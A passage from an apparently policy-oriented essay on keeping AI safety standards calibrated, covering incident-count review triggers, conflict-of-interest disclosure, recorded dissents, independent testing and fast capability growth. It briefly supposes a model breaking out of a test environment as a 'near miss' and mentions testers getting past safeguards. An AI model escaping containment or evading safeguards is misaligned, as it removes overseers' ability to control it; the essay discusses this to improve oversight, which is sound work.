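Trust can also speed up warnings. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability can call someone she knows at the company and have the model checked that day, while a stranger's email might wait for weeks. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. Warnings that stay private can prevent harm, but they do not help outsiders judge whether a standard is working.

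A third reply is that these experts do not think alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Amodei agrees that the risks are serious but runs a company that builds frontier models. Their disagreement about whether to keep building these models is good evidence that the experts do not all hold the same position, and it gives outsiders arguments to compare.

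However, people who disagree in public may not judge the details independently. Two people can disagree about the chance of a catastrophe while trusting the same test for dangerous capabilities. If the test misses something, both will misjudge the model. Standards consist largely of such details, which people debate publicly much less than whether AI will kill everyone.

### From ties to text

None of this research shows that personal or financial ties have made a safety standard less accurate. Zhu measured how the texts changed but not who caused the changes, and Roytburg and Miller measured ties without testing whether they affected standards. Roytburg and Miller argue that the split between safety and ethics has carried over into policy, with international safety reports neglecting fairness and UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics neglecting catastrophic risks. This is plausible, but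 they did not trace either document's contents to its authors' networks.

The best-documented influence is on the frameworks. In 2023, the testing team at Christiano's organisation developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", which ties stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and credited the team with the idea. Other companies followed with similar frameworks. A small group therefore openly shaped the text of an important set of voluntary rules. It may well have improved them, since most companies had no such rules before.

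Researchers could test this more directly using Zhu's public collection of frameworks. They could check whether companies whose drafters had worked together used more similar thresholds than other companies, after allowing for the fact that anyone can copy a published document. They could then look at dangerous behaviour discovered after a model's release and see whether those companies' tests had missed the same things.

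## Which rules would keep AI safety standards calibrated?

Some safeguards are easy enough to adopt before there is proof that personal ties have distorted AI safety standards. The most useful one would reopen a standard whenever many more incidents occur than the standard led people to expect. This would work even if everyone on the committee had made the same mistake. Other rules could improve the committee's first estimate, or give outsiders the money and access to find errors in it.

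### Counting incidents

Suppose a committee unanimously approves a standard which implies that any AI system that passes its tests has at most a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in any year. The standard defines a serious incident in advance, for example as a death or a break-in to another organisation's computers. Companies then run such systems for a total of 300 system-years, such as 300 systems for one year or 100 systems for three. If the claim is right, we would expect about three incidents at most, but nine occur.

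This could be bad luck. If incidents are independent and occur at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k incidents when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 3, the probabilities of zero to eight incidents add up to 99.6%, so the chance of nine or more is about 0.4%, or 1 in 260. The committee's vote is not part of the calculation, so nine incidents would be just as surprising if the standard had passed by a single vote.

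Members who believe in their standard will be tempted to explain the nine incidents away, so the committee should choose the number that triggers a review before anyone has seen the data. This table shows how likely two possible triggers are to cause a review over 300 system-years:

| Trigger | True risk 1% a year | True risk 2% a year | True risk 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more incidents | 8% | 55% | 88% |
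| 8 or more incidents | 1% | 26% | 68% |

With a trigger of eight, the committee would rarely hold a needless review, but if the true risk were double the claim, it would miss the error about three times out of four. A trigger of six is probably better, because a needless review takes a few months of meetings, while missing a necessary one could lead to deaths. The committee would still need fixed review dates to catch errors that the trigger misses.

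The closest precedent is the IASB's post-implementation review, which has a schedule but no numerical trigger and can take years to change anything. An AI standards body could set a stricter rule. Someone outside the committee should keep the count. Once it reached the trigger, the committee would have 90 days to revise the standard or publish its reasons for keeping it. Meanwhile, the standard would carry a notice giving both the observed rate and the claimed rate, in this example 3% and 1% a year.

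### When the count misleads

Companies may not report every incident, especially if reports lead to stricter rules. If the true risk is 3% but companies report only half of their incidents, the chance of reaching a trigger of eight reported incidents falls from 68% to 9%. Under-reporting can hide a bad standard, but nine known incidents would still count against it, because any unreported ones would make the record worse. Penalties for concealment would help, and so would reports from victims and insurers.

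Companies could also dilute the figures. If they added 600 system-years from simple systems that almost never cause harm, the expected number of incidents would rise from three to nine, and the nine that occurred would look normal. The standard therefore has to define which systems count.

Incidents may also be connected. Many AI products run on the same few models, so one flaw can cause incidents in several products at once. Suppose incidents always come in groups of three with a common cause. The standard would then predict one group in 300 system-years, but three would have occurred. The chance of three or more is 8%, which is much weaker evidence than 0.4%. A sensible committee would still investigate, because three separate flaws would have got past its tests.

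Combining incident counts from different generations of models can also hide a problem with the newer ones. Suppose older models ran for 200 system-years without an incident, and newer ones ran for 100 system-years with four. The standard implies three incidents over the full 300 system-years, and if it were right, four or more would still occur 35% of the time, so the total looks fine. But the standard implies only one incident for the newer models, and the chance of four or more is about 2%. The committee should therefore count each generation separately. It also has to choose the groups in advance, because anyone who divides the data in enough ways will eventually find an alarming group.

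### Knowing who is speaking

A trigger corrects a standard only after something has gone wrong, so improving the first estimate would help too. Members could start by disclosing their employers, main clients and funders. On a committee like JTC 21, this would let the chair check whether experts from several countries have the same manager.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) shows how little effort it takes to disclose contributors' affiliations. It is a report on California's frontier AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Notes beside the names of six of its 18 writers and advisers give their employer at the time and, in most cases, their current one. One has moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and two to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Readers can take these moves into account without assuming that anyone was biased.

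Precedent gives only moderate support for requiring disclosure. The IETF's public mailing lists show that a standards body can work in the open, but studies of medical guidelines leave it unclear how much financial conflicts change the advice. The main burden would fall on consultants who have promised their clients confidentiality. A company could evade the rule by paying someone through a trade association, so members would have to name the original source of the money.

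Once the chair knows each expert's employer, they can count support by employer as well as by person. Suppose 20 people support a test for dangerous capabilities, and 12 of them work for one company. The other eight all have different employers, so the supporters come from nine employers. If the errors of the 12 colleagues have a correlation of 0.5, their combined judgment is only about as informative as that of 1.8 independent experts, so counting them as one is more accurate than counting them as 12.

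The IETF limits each employer to two seats on its nominating committee. This is a good precedent for capping a company's numbers, but not for measuring technical support by employer. Counting by employer takes almost no work if people reliably disclose their affiliations, but it can hide real disagreement among colleagues, so the chair should publish totals by both person and employer. A company could still inflate its count by registering subsidiaries or recruiting its business partners.

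Hiding authors' names for the first reading would stop busy experts from choosing what to read based on who wrote it. The IETF's accidental experiment supports this for individual submissions, but not clearly for drafts that a group has already adopted. For AI, hiding names would matter most when a committee chooses which proposed tests to examine. An unknown student's test might then be read as carefully as one from a famous laboratory.

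Even without names, reviewers will often recognise a colleague's style or have seen the work online, and an author who wants to be recognised can make sure of it. Reviewers should therefore score a proposal without names and learn the names afterwards, when they need to check for conflicts of interest.

### Writing down what people expect

Before the committee discusses a risk, each member could privately write down an estimate. Suppose nine members put the yearly chance of a serious incident at 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8%, then agree on 1% after discussion. Unless the standard included the first estimates, its readers would not know that one member had started at 8%.

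The Zurich experiment on students' estimates supports recording opinions early, though engineers can exchange arguments as well as numbers. This would take perhaps an hour per meeting. A member could try to raise the result by writing 50% instead of 8%. That would increase the average from 2.4% to 7% but leave the median at 1%, so the committee should use the median. It could also test members on related questions with known answers, as Cooke does.

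Dissenting members could publish numerical predictions along with their reasons. Suppose the majority estimates the risk of an incident at 1% a year per system, and one dissenter estimates 3%. Nine incidents in 300 system-years would be about 49 times as likely under the dissenter's estimate as under the majority's. Three incidents would be about 15 times as likely under the majority's estimate. Accounting boards publish dissents, but without numerical predictions it is hard to tell afterwards who was right.

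*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for writing the principles that guide AI models, makes a related case for keeping the losing side's text. It argues that minority versions of disputed provisions should appear beside the main version with the same standing, because a document that "stores only winners cannot be audited for capture". If the same group is in the minority at every revision, readers can see this only if its position was recorded.

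Beltoft and colleagues reserve this treatment for disagreements about values and exclude factual disputes that evidence could settle. A committee writing a safety standard should record factual disputes too, because the evidence may take years to arrive. Recording them takes little effort, but a member could game the system by making dozens of vague predictions and later advertising the one that came true. Each prediction should therefore include a probability and a date, and the committee should publish every member's full record.

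### Who tests, and who pays?

Companies that build frontier models also do much of the testing. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results and make them hard to generalise.

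Paid outside testers could attack both the model and the standard's tests. NIST's cryptography competitions are a strong precedent, since outsiders broke many designs that their designers had defended. However, AI test results are harder to interpret than a broken code, because people can argue about whether a model's behaviour in a test means that it is dangerous. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. Outside testers who borrow an AI company's methods can therefore repeat its mistakes.

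*Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes some outside testers as checking a company's conclusions by different methods, and others as adding expertise or staff the company lacks. It suggests that developers may combine these roles. Extra staff are useful, but a company that chooses its own mix could get help with its tests without letting anyone challenge the results.

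A company could also hire several testers and publish only the best result. If four independent testers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that at least one misses it is 76%. To prevent this, the standard could require companies to register each outside test before it begins and publish a summary of every result.

Testers also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many outside assessors are small and so risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Access can create a similar dependence. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".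 The same loss could put an assessor out of business if its only work is testing unreleased models.

FASB's levy offers a partial precedent. Every developer above a certain size could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the testers. This would stop a company from dismissing a tester it disliked, but FASB's history suggests that politicians would then become the main source of pressure. Setting the levy for several years at a time would ease that pressure. Interface, a European think tank, prefers that governments pay for assessments through grants and competitions, which would spread the cost but leave assessors exposed to budget cuts.

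### Measuring a risk and accepting it

Estimating how likely a system is to cause harm is separate from deciding how much harm to tolerate. If one group does both, it may adjust the estimate to justify the decision it wants. Medical panels that use GRADE keep the two steps separate, though the same panel often does both.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, finds that frontier companies define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. Under a stricter arrangement, one group would publish a risk estimate and its uncertainty, and a different group would decide what to do. If the first group estimated the risk at 3% a year, the second could still approve the system because it would save many lives, but it would have to say that it was accepting a 3% risk and could not lower the figure to 1%.

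Governments can also give the same official a role in both setting a standard and judging what meets it. Under President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI, the director of the NSA helps set the classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability and also decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper concedes that this would add time and cost, but argues that the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

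Formally separating the people who measure from the people who decide may not be enough, since the second group can still put pressure on the first. NIST's AI centre sits in the Commerce Department, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The same report says the commerce secretary had, six months earlier, invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Closer coordination could speed up decisions, but it makes it harder to know whether a finding reflects the tests or the policy. The centre could protect itself by publishing its estimates on a fixed date, before the White House decides what to do about them.

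### Disasters too rare to count

The incident example works because a 1% annual risk produces a few incidents in 300 system-years. Some feared outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic, should be much rarer and are too harmful to wait for. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than a standard's stated 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 system-years without a disaster, and companies would have replaced the models long before then.

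Near misses, such as a model breaking out of a test environment but doing little damage, occur more often than disasters. Suppose experts think one near miss in 100 would have become a disaster if circumstances had been slightly different. A yearly disaster risk of 1 in 10,000 per system then implies a near-miss rate of 1% a year, or three expected in 300 system-years. If nine occur, the earlier calculation applies, and the committee should look again.

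The ratio of one in 100 is the weak point. If the true ratio is one in 300, a disaster risk of 1 in 10,000 would produce nine near misses. The committee should publish the ratio and who estimated it, and reconsider it after each near miss. Companies may also be reluctant to report near misses that nobody else knows about. Aviation partly solved this by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but a company that fears lawsuits or losing customers will need more than a promise of fair treatment.

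Committees can learn even sooner by predicting test results. For example, members might predict that outside testers will get past a safeguard in fewer than two out of 100 attempts, and find out within weeks whether they were right. Accurate predictions show that members understand the safeguard, but are only weak evidence for their estimate of how often a breach would lead to disaster.

### Secrets

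Companies can withhold a great deal from the public to protect trade secrets and to avoid helping attackers by publishing the details of dangerous tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

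METR negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the hidden evidence, but they know how much of the argument depends on it. A standards body could require the same disclosures from every assessor and let a second assessor with security clearance see the full evidence.

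Most of the rules discussed here require disclosing very little dangerous information. A list of employers, the number of incidents or a dissenter's estimate of 3% cannot help anyone build a weapon. A body that keeps these secret should have to give a separate reason for each.

### Slow committees and rival factions

Opening a committee to more people can delay its work or let in a group that wants to take it over. Both problems were raised when many new countries joined ISO's work on document formats. Disclosure and counting by employer make a takeover harder but do not prevent it.

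Beltoft and colleagues tested their process in a simulation with software agents. It remained stable even when half of the participating citizens had bad intentions, provided that at least 75% of the deciding committee had good ones. This supports letting anyone comment while protecting the smaller group that decides. But the simulation assumes that most of the committee is well-intentioned, and a faction would try to take control of it. A standards body could draw committee members at random from qualified volunteers, as the IETF does for its nominating committee, and remove those who repeatedly fail to vote.

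### Models that change faster than committees

The hardest objection to answer is that standards take too long to write while AI improves quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Europe's quality management standard took just over three years from request to adoption. At the current pace, time horizons would double ten times in three years, roughly a thousandfold increase. Danger may not grow at the same rate, but a test designed at the start could easily be useless by the end.

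A standard can keep up with AI progress better if it has two parts. The main text would contain what should change slowly, such as the acceptable level of risk, the definition of an incident, and the rules on disclosure and dissent. A technical annex would contain the tests and thresholds, which a smaller group could revise every six months. At the current pace, time horizons would still grow about threefold between revisions, but that is easier to plan for.

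The history of the internet supports frequent revision. Bucknall and colleagues compare the IETF's protocols, which engineers tested and improved as they went, with a rival set called OSI. National delegations spent years trying to specify OSI completely before anyone had built it. The result was so complex that it was hard to make products work together, and by the early 1990s many of the committees were coordinating by email over the internet protocols that OSI was supposed to replace. But the internet's designers had put off security, and adding it later was difficult. In 1988, a worm disabled more than 6,000 computers. So an annex that changes quickly still needs outsiders to attack it before companies rely on it.

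Updating tests is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. If tasks have to get longer as models improve, each revision will cost more than the last, which is another reason for a shared fund.

Thresholds in the annex would also need a margin for error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is a little over four months of progress, so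 a company could cross a threshold several months before its tests showed it.

A small group that can change an annex quickly can also weaken it quickly, as companies have sometimes weakened their own frameworks. The standards body could let the group tighten a test immediately but require the full procedure to loosen one. Each revision should also restate how much risk a passing system poses, so that nobody can relax a test and keep the old claim of 1% risk.

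### What reformers want

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would create parts of this system, though most concern who tests models and who can stop them. California's law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can check. Ziosi and colleagues support this as a first step and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They also want California to improve its ability to assess models and to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

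A House bill introduced in July 2026 would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the Senate's leading Democrat on technology policy, released a framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In November, three members of the House outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, penalize violations, and create emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

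Some companies accept part of this. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The accord that OpenAI and other companies signed with Trump that month is voluntary, although Rugaber and colleagues quote a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

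The sharpest disagreement is over who writes the rules. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many other organisations in opposing letting companies set their own safety standards and calling for mandatory independent audits. They have a good case for having someone other than the companies set the limits. But government standards can be miscalibrated too, as Dual EC showed, so an agency would need the same predictions, published dissents and reviews.

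State laws are the other main dispute. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The signatories of the ARI letter oppose giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would let states add protections. Different state rules cost companies more to follow, but if two states require different tests, researchers can see which test catches more of the models that later cause trouble.

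Such comparisons will require companies to report how many systems they ran and for how long, as well as any incidents, because nine incidents are alarming in 300 system-years but unremarkable in 900.
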